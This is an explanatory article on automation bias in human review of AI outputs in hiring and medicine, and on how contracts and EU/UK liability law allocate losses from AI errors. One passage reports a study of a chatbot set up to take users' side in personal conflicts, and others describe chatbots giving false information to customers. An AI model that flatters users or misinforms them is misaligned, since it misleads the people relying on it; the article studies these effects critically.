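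Some evidence from real employers also suggests that overriding a tool can make hiring worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment AI, cites a 2018 study of 15 service companies. Managers in that study who appeared to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. This is only a correlation, and those managers may have had harder jobs to fill.

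Better AI can make recruiters less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* studied 181 professional recruiters who assessed applicants for a software engineering job using AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each CV and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. So as an AI makes fewer errors, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

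### Doctors given wrong answers

In medicine, researchers can often compare a decision with a known right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%.

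Newer trials use chatbots, which explain their advice in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the rest could consult versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points.

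The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to ignore the chatbot, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

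In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

The AI still did better alone than the doctors did with its help. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, calculated from the study's counts. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, so c was about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, so f was about 10%.

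This doesn't mean hospitals should leave skin conditions to the software. The AI may have seen the questions in training, since they came from existing test collections. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, a Llama 4 model with the same search system was right only 62% of the time. The question formats differ too much for a direct comparison, but a reviewer has far more errors to catch when an AI is wrong that often.

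### When people and AI do better together

"Better together" can mean that people with AI do better than people alone, or better than AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool needs the first comparison. An employer deciding whether to add a reviewer to a hiring tool needs the second, which is what the formula measures. The dermatology doctors did better with AI than without it, but they did not do better than the AI alone.

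Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both only when people alone did better than the AI alone.

Later trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, access made no significant difference, although GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

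Breast screening is a good example of people and AI working well together. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two. According to results published in 2025, screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, which was about the same size. The false alarm rates were similar (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

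A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, and the AI's scores directed extra attention to the patients most likely to need it. The radiologists could also judge the images for themselves, and a biopsy could later show whether a suspected cancer was real. The recruiter in the hiring example, who confirms rejections in batches, has none of these advantages. But the trial did not test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists improved on the AI's results.

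In the German PRAIM study of about 463,000 women, published in 2025, an AI system also checked radiologists' readings. It raised an alert when a radiologist had marked as normal a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists who used the AI detected 17.6% more cancers than those who did not, with no increase in the share of women called back. Because radiologists chose when to use it, the comparison is weaker than MASAI's. An employer could do the same by having recruiters read applications first, then using an AI tool to flag good candidates they may have missed.

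A study of real decisions suggests that reviewers use information the tool lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff, who could draw on the call itself and the family's records, were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong.

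### What might raise the catch rate

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the main remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Any remedy has to be judged by its effect on both f and c, since a reviewer who distrusts everything will catch more of the AI's errors but also introduce more new ones.

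Some evidence supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that this and similar ways of making people think first reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. But Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that reviewers who decide first catch more errors (a higher c) but also reject more correct outputs (a higher f). In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than it seems.

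More time per case also seems to help. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict how students would perform, and those with more time moved further away from wrong AI predictions. This is good evidence against reviewing rejections in 1.6 seconds each, but we can't infer much from it about whether five minutes is better than two. Extra time is also less useful if the reviewer has nothing to check, and a score of 41 is very hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

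The evidence that explanations help reviewers catch errors is mixed. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. Chanda and colleagues found that sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of those wrong answers may have been more plausible anyway. Still, a well-written reason for a bad score might persuade a recruiter in a similar way.

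A warning about a particular case is more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's advice, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice.

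This helps by showing the reviewer where to look. A recruiter who cannot read 9,000 applications could begin with the 500 on which several models disagree. However, other models may detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because models can share blind spots. If all of them undervalue foreign degrees, the light will be green when it should be red. The trial also can't separate the benefit of the traffic light from that of the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy.

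The evidence for training reviewers is weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 doctors had taken a course in AI literacy, so the trial tested whether trained doctors did better with a chatbot, not whether training improved their judgment of it. Yet KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university's announcement of a talk, credits the course with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in what appears to be the same trial. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson did not stop high-school students from accepting ChatGPT's wrong answers, but made them ignore more of its correct ones.

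Training on bias may help a little more. In the University of Washington study, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But the individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so employers should not rely on this effect.

Planting errors as a test might keep reviewers alert, and the best evidence for this comes from searches for rare objects. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airport scanners insert fictional weapons into real images partly for this reason. An employer could similarly insert wrong scores and tell the recruiter afterwards which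 ones they missed.

This finding also means that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in these experiments, where errors were more common. Researchers planted errors in 12 of 40 mammograms and in three of six written cases, whereas a tool with a 5% error rate is wrong once in 20 outputs. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in their real work.

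Letting reviewers disagree without penalty is sensible, but the evidence that it helps is mostly indirect. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right. None of the hiring or medical trials described here varied what happened to reviewers who disagreed. Staff on the Allegheny hotline resisted wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool, so a moderate obstacle does not always stop people.

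### What a warning label does

Suppliers often add a general warning that AI can make mistakes. The warning costs almost nothing to add, but the evidence suggests that it changes what people think of an AI more than how they use its advice.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot set up to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A stronger warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it. But people who saw this warning were just as convinced that they were in the right as people who saw no label, and no more willing to repair the conflict.

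People may find flattery about their own behaviour harder to resist than a wrong score for a stranger, so a closer test is *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, a randomised trial with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Only some saw the usual warning to check important information, and it did not work.

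*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, found that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people felt it influenced them. This result deserves little weight because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5.

In the European hiring experiment, the professionals received a much more specific warning that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate by gender or nationality. They still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. The warning was far clearer than a line in a supplier's terms, but it did not prevent the discrimination. Everyone who used the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have followed the AI even more without it.

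### Testing reviewers instead of using a checklist

An organisation can check its human oversight with a checklist of the right measures or with an empirical test of whether those measures work. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers would work with the system for a set time while someone measured how many errors they noticed and whether their corrections were right.

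A checklist can fail to show how well reviewers catch errors. The recruitment checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes sensible questions about whether more than one person oversees each case and whether they know the risks of automation bias. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had been through 20 hours of training and could have answered yes to the question about risks, but they still did worse when the advice was wrong.

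Like Green, Walter (2023) would allow human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for the law to require tests of human oversight. The main objections are practical. Langer and colleagues point out that tests need time and expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them after the software or staff change. Fairness is especially hard to test because people define it in conflicting ways. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by testing reviewers when a checklist gives no clear answer.

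In the hiring example, a useful test must measure both c and f. Suppose a panel of experienced recruiters agrees on the right result for 1,050 old applications. The employer gives the recruiter 1,000 of them with the right result and 50 with a wrong one, without saying which is which. Errors are then about as rare as they would be at a 5% error rate.

If the recruiter corrects 30 of the 50 errors, c is 60%, but with a sample this small the true figure could be from about 46% to 74%. If they wrongly overturn 20 of the 1,000 correct results, f is 2%, with a range of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. For review to help, c must be above 21% at the lower end of that range and above 55% at the upper end. The review probably helps, but because c could be as low as 46%, the employer could not be sure, even after about 88 hours of testing at five minutes per application.

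A supplier could get a more precise estimate by pooling tests from many clients, but the result would describe an average recruiter rather than this employer's. Even planting just 50 faulty files would expose a very bad review, since a recruiter who found only three would almost certainly have a catch rate below the 38% needed when f is 2%.

This test would still miss the bias in the University of Washington study, where no single choice looked wrong. To find that kind of bias, the employer could put the same CVs through the whole process under different names, with and without the tool's recommendations, and compare how often each version reaches an interview.

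## What a contract can and cannot shift

Even a careful reviewer misses some errors, and somebody has to pay for the harm they cause. Suppliers and clients use contracts to settle in advance who does the checking and who pays. Whether this works depends on what they want to move:

| What the parties want to move | In the hiring example | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| A task | Reading the rejected applications | Give it to whoever agrees to do it |
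| A cost | Paying for wrongful rejections | Move it between supplier and employer, within legal limits |
| A public duty | Assigning competent people to oversee the tool | Usually nothing, because the law names the company that owes it |
| An outsider's claim | A rejected applicant's discrimination suit | Nothing by itself, because the applicant has not signed |

A contract between companies does not bind the regulator or the applicant, but it can decide which company ultimately bears the loss. If an employer pays an agency to read applications and the agency instead confirms rejections in batches, an applicant can sue the employer, and the employer can then sue the agency. The employer is left with the loss if the agency has gone bankrupt.

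### Four ways to move a cost

Suppliers mainly use four tools to move costs to clients, and the same contract often contains all of them.

- A warranty exclusion reduces what the supplier promises. If it never promised accurate scores, a wrong score may not be a breach of contract at all.
- A liability cap leaves the client with a claim but limits how much it can recover.
- An indemnity makes one party cover the other's losses from specified claims, such as a lawsuit by an applicant.
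- An acknowledgement records that the client knows the output may be wrong, which makes it harder for the client to complain later that it was.

Companies combine these tools in very different ways. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a blog post by a company that sells alerts about changes in suppliers' terms, compares several recent contracts. Docker, which makes tools for developers, disclaims all liability for what an AI agent does, even if the harm was foreseeable. Its customers must also defend it against other people's claims over the agent's actions. Splunk, a data analysis company, appears to remain liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. Its customers cover claims that arise because they misused the features or failed to apply the required human oversight.

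Splunk's approach is easier to defend because each side pays roughly for what it could have prevented. Docker's approach may make a customer pay for a fault that only Docker could have found.

### The reasonableness test in English law

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A clause that limits liability for other losses caused by negligence must be reasonable, and so must a clause in the business's own standard terms that limits liability for breach of contract. The supplier has to prove that the clause was reasonable when the parties made the contract. The court can consider their bargaining power and whether the client knew about the clause. If the clause caps liability, the court also considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

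Two older software cases show that whether courts uphold a liability cap depends on the circumstances. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate its population, set a local tax too low and lose about £1.3 million. The courts found the contract's £100,000 cap on the supplier's liability unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the price of the software, about £105,000, against a claim of around £5.5 million. Both companies were experienced, had similar bargaining power and had negotiated the terms.

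A small employer that had to accept a large supplier's standard terms could challenge a liability cap of one year's fees with some hope of success. A bank that negotiated the cap in return for a lower price probably could not.

According to the law firm EM Law (2026), a broad statement that AI output may be inaccurate is unlikely to protect a supplier completely, while specific, carefully drafted disclaimers are harder to challenge. The firm adds that an acknowledgement can create a "contractual estoppel", which prevents a party from denying something it agreed was true. A client that accepted that some output would be wrong might then be unable to sue over inaccurate output.

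An employer's general acknowledgement that a tool makes occasional mistakes should work better against a complaint about one odd score than against a complaint about a consistent bias. The employer has not obviously accepted, for example, that the tool takes ten points off everyone who has had a career break. The acknowledgement would be weaker still if the supplier knew about the penalty and did not disclose it.

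A client can also use a contract to make a promise of human review more credible. If a supplier offers its own reviewers as part of the service, the client could ask for a fixed payment for each review they skip. Since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts refuse to enforce such a payment only if it is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that a client may have a legitimate interest in keeping people able to take over from the AI, which could justify a payment larger than its actual loss, but it says that no court is known to have accepted this argument.

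### Terms for consumers

Consumers have much stronger protection. If a jobseeker pays for an app that scores CVs, the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the app to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and the seller cannot remove these rights in its terms. EM Law notes that the standard depends on the context, and that a small glitch in a video game, for example, would not breach it. An app sold as a rough guide could probably give a slightly low score now and then without breaching the standard, but one that regularly ignored half the CV would be hard to call satisfactory.

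In the EU, the Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 applies to terms that a business has not individually negotiated with a consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The directive's examples of terms that may be unfair include those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury, and those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the business performs the contract badly.

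An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually still applies. The EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts may not rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable. A supplier that caps its liability for everything, including injuries, therefore risks losing the whole cap, so it would be safer to exclude injuries from it.

Under the directive, courts cannot assess the fairness of terms that define the main subject of the contract, as long as these are in plain language. A supplier might argue that "this app gives general information only" is such a term because it describes what the supplier sells. That argument is much weaker for a clause saying that the customer can never claim compensation.

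Neither set of consumer rules gives the applicant in the hiring example much protection, because the applicant did not buy the tool and the employer that did is a business. National law determines how far the employer can challenge the supplier's terms. German courts, for example, can also review standard terms between businesses.

### Which AI Act duties a contract can allocate

An employer can outsource nearly all the practical work the EU AI Act requires. It could pay the supplier to store the logs, a law firm to draft the notices to applicants and an agency to review the scores. Article 26 does not require the people who oversee a high-risk system to be the deployer's own employees.

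But the employer remains the deployer if the agency uses the tool under the employer's authority. It must still ensure that the agency's reviewers are suitable and have enough support. If they confirm 9,000 rejections in an afternoon, a regulator can fine the employer, even if its contract required careful work. The employer's care in choosing and supervising the agency might reduce the fine. A recruitment agency that runs the tool under its own authority, perhaps for several employers at once, may be a deployer too.

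The employer could sue the agency for breach of contract, but it may be unable to recover the fine. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal did not let the supermarket chain recover a competition penalty from its former directors and employees, because the penalty was for the company's own breach. If companies could always pass on their fines, they would have less reason to obey the rules. Courts in other countries may decide such cases differently.

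The Act makes one explicit exception, for rebranded high-risk systems. The European Commission confirms in its draft guidelines that the companies involved can agree who takes on a provider's obligations. For example, a consultancy that sells another company's hiring tool under its own brand could agree with the original developer that the developer will keep those obligations. This makes sense because the consultancy may have changed only the logo.

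The Commission does not mention such agreements for companies that become providers by modifying a system or changing its purpose. This omission suggests that a contract cannot undo the change of role in those cases. An employer that turns an email assistant into a tool for ranking applicants would then have a provider's duties even if the assistant's developer agreed by contract to take them on. It is less clear whether an agreement about a rebranded system binds a regulator or only the two companies.

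Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the rule covers a wide range of suppliers, including those that supply tools and services. Free and open-source components are mostly exempt. The agreement helps the provider do its duty but does not transfer that duty to the supplier.

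The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 may settle some of these questions. According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), the Commission intended to develop them during 2026, but it does not appear to have published them by early December.

### The new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU law gives people injured by defective software a stronger claim against its makers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. Alex Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that this ends an old dispute about whether software was covered, and that the rule applies to cloud services as well as installed programs.

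The maker is liable even if it was careful. The injured person must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Proving this could be very difficult for someone who cannot inspect the software, so the directive helps claimants in several ways. Suppose tumour-detection software misses a tumour, and the patient's treatment starts a year late:

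1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. The court can protect trade secrets while doing so.
2. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective. It does the same if the software obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
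3. If the software was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence may matter a lot for AI, whose makers cannot always predict how it will behave. However, a maker that still controls its software can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

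Article 15 forbids the maker to limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person by contract. So neither a liability cap in the hospital's contract nor a clause making the hospital responsible for checking every scan reduces what the patient can recover. Under Article 13, the maker's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else's mistake, such as a radiologist's careless review, also contributed to the harm, but the patient's own fault can reduce it.

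A warning can still have some effect, because the court considers how the maker presented the product when deciding what safety people could expect. But according to the directive's preamble, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. For example, "A doctor must check all results" may be a fair instruction for software that misses a few faint tumours, but it would be a poor excuse for software that misses most of the obvious ones.

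Once the patient has been paid, the companies can argue about who should bear the cost, and their contracts matter again. If a hospital's poor review contributed to the harm, national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital, subject to their contract. The developer of a defective AI model inside the product can also be liable, as the maker of a component. The directive lets a company that builds software into its product agree not to recover its losses from the software's developer, if that developer is a small business.

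### Late national laws

The directive applies only to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Each EU country must also turn it into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this with less than four months left to do so. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

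Germany has since passed its law, which it published on 27 October. In Austria, Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although the justice ministry had consulted on a draft.

These delays matter because a directive does not normally create obligations between private parties until a country puts it into national law. A patient in a country that is late could ask the court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or might be able to sue the state for the delay, but both are harder than relying on a law written for the purpose.

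Even the countries that are on time will differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions for complex cases.

### Lost jobs and refused loans

People can claim compensation under the directive only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. Financial losses are covered only if they result from one of these kinds of damage. A patient who can't work because of a missed tumour can therefore claim lost earnings, but an applicant who was turned down for a job because of a faulty score cannot claim the salary.

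The preamble lists pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination as harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive therefore does not cover a borrower wrongly refused a mortgage either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand may have to pay for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

An applicant who developed depression after repeated rejections might have a claim for psychological harm. They would have to show that the hiring tool was unsafe, not just unfair, and that it caused the illness. A court may well be sceptical, since many people receive rejections and the applicant may have had other problems at the time.

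The applicant can still use other laws. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, and EU equality law makes the employer disprove discrimination once the applicant has established facts that suggest it. But an applicant who has seen neither the scores nor the other applications may struggle to find such facts.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for claimants alleging fault to obtain evidence and prove causation. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case that would become easier. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 and has not replaced it.

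Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. That answer is incomplete because the Act lets authorities fine companies but does not give a rejected applicant a right to compensation.

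### Warnings in court

Few courts have yet ruled on the legal effect of warnings about AI output. In the best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the company did not properly raise its terms.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline refused to pay, pointing out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. It also argued, in the words of the British Columbia tribunal, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The Stack's *In “remarkable” court submission, Air Canada argued its chatbot is responsible* reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

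The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and did not expect Moffatt to check the chatbot's answer against another page. The decision is a useful precedent for people who rely on a company's AI, but it came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have helped the airline, because Air Canada mentioned its conditions of carriage without providing the relevant text.

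A German court reached a similar result in 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot falsely said its two doctors were specialists. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and banned the false statements, but allowed an appeal. In California, a 2025 law stops companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still argue that somebody else was partly to blame.

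The most direct test of a disclaimer so far is LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), a Munich regional court's judgment against Google. Google's AI summaries had linked two publishers to subscription traps and other dishonest practices, apparently by confusing them with unrelated businesses. According to Kenneth Boyd's *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (2026), Google argued that its notice, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", freed it from liability.

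The court disagreed and treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as search results. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found the notice insufficient to protect Google. Google must stop repeating most of the disputed statements or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment is an interim injunction from a lower court, and Google plans to appeal. The case also concerns a company's reputation, so a court might treat a hiring score differently.

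A Chinese court gave more weight to what a developer had told its users. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, describes a man who sued after a chatbot invented a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court found the developer not liable, partly because of the developer's safety assessment, its efforts to make the output accurate and what it had told users about the service.

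The man in Hangzhou was using the chatbot himself and could have checked its answer. But the publishers in Munich were not the users Google addressed in its notice, and they could not make anyone else double-check the summary. A rejected applicant is in much the same position as the publishers. The supplier may have warned the employer that scores can be wrong, but the applicant cannot make the recruiter act on that warning.

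### A €2 million claim

The hiring example shows how these clauses would divide a loss. Suppose the tool takes ten points off for career breaks, which affects more women than men. Rejected applicants sue the employer for discrimination and win €2 million. The employer pays the supplier €100,000 a year, and the contract caps what each company can recover from the other at twelve months' fees.

If the supplier has broken the contract, the employer can recover €100,000 and bears the other €1.9 million, or 95% of the loss. If the supplier has also validly excluded any promise that its scores are fair, the employer may recover nothing, but the applicants receive €2 million either way.

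The same cap could hurt the supplier if the applicants sued the supplier instead, as Derek Mobley sued Workday in the United States. If the supplier had to pay them €2 million, it could recover only €100,000 from the employer. Suppliers therefore often ask for an indemnity that the cap does not cover, so that they could pass the whole €2 million to an employer that had skipped the required review.

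The law firm Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* recommends dividing the risk according to what each party controls. The supplier would be responsible for how it built and tested the product, and the client for the data and instructions it supplied, its own changes and any agreed review it failed to carry out. The parties could keep the ordinary liability cap for most defects and set a higher one for particular risks, such as breaches of regulation.

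Suppose €1.5 million of the €2 million relates to applicants who lost points because of the supplier's model, and the other €500,000 to applicants the employer rejected under its own rule requiring ten years of continuous work. The contract required a recruiter to read every application below the threshold, but the recruiter confirmed the rejections in batches. A proper review would have prevented 40% of the losses from the model, or €600,000.

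| Contract | Supplier bears | Employer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of €100,000 | €100,000 | €1.9 million |
| Split by control, with the same cap | €100,000 | €1.9 million |
| Split by control, with a €1 million cap, but the supplier pays nothing if the employer skipped the review | €0 | €2 million |
| Split by control, with a €1 million cap, and the employer bears only what the review would have prevented | €900,000 | €1.1 million |

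The clause about control changes nothing unless the parties also raise the cap. How the contract treats a skipped review matters just as much. Under the third contract, if the review is skipped, the supplier does not have to pay even for errors that a good reviewer would have missed. Reviewers miss so many errors that these could account for most of the loss.

The fourth contract gives the employer a financial reason to review applications properly and the supplier a financial reason to fix its model. A proper review would cut the employer's share from €1.1 million to €500,000, while reading the 9,000 applications would cost only about €15,000 in staff time. The employer would save the same €600,000 under the ordinary cap, because it bears nearly all the losses there. The main change is for the supplier, which would save €900,000 by fixing its model, compared with €100,000 under the ordinary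 cap.

Under this arrangement, the companies could spend years arguing about whether a review would have prevented 40% of the losses or 20%, whereas twelve months' fees are easy to calculate. They could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to settle the figure with a test using planted errors. The supplier would also want to charge more for accepting a possible loss of nine times its annual fee.

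A higher cap is also worth little if the supplier cannot pay. A start-up with €300,000 in the bank cannot pay a €900,000 share by itself, and insurance may not cover the rest. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Before relying on the higher cap, the employer should check that the supplier's policy covers discrimination claims caused by its AI.
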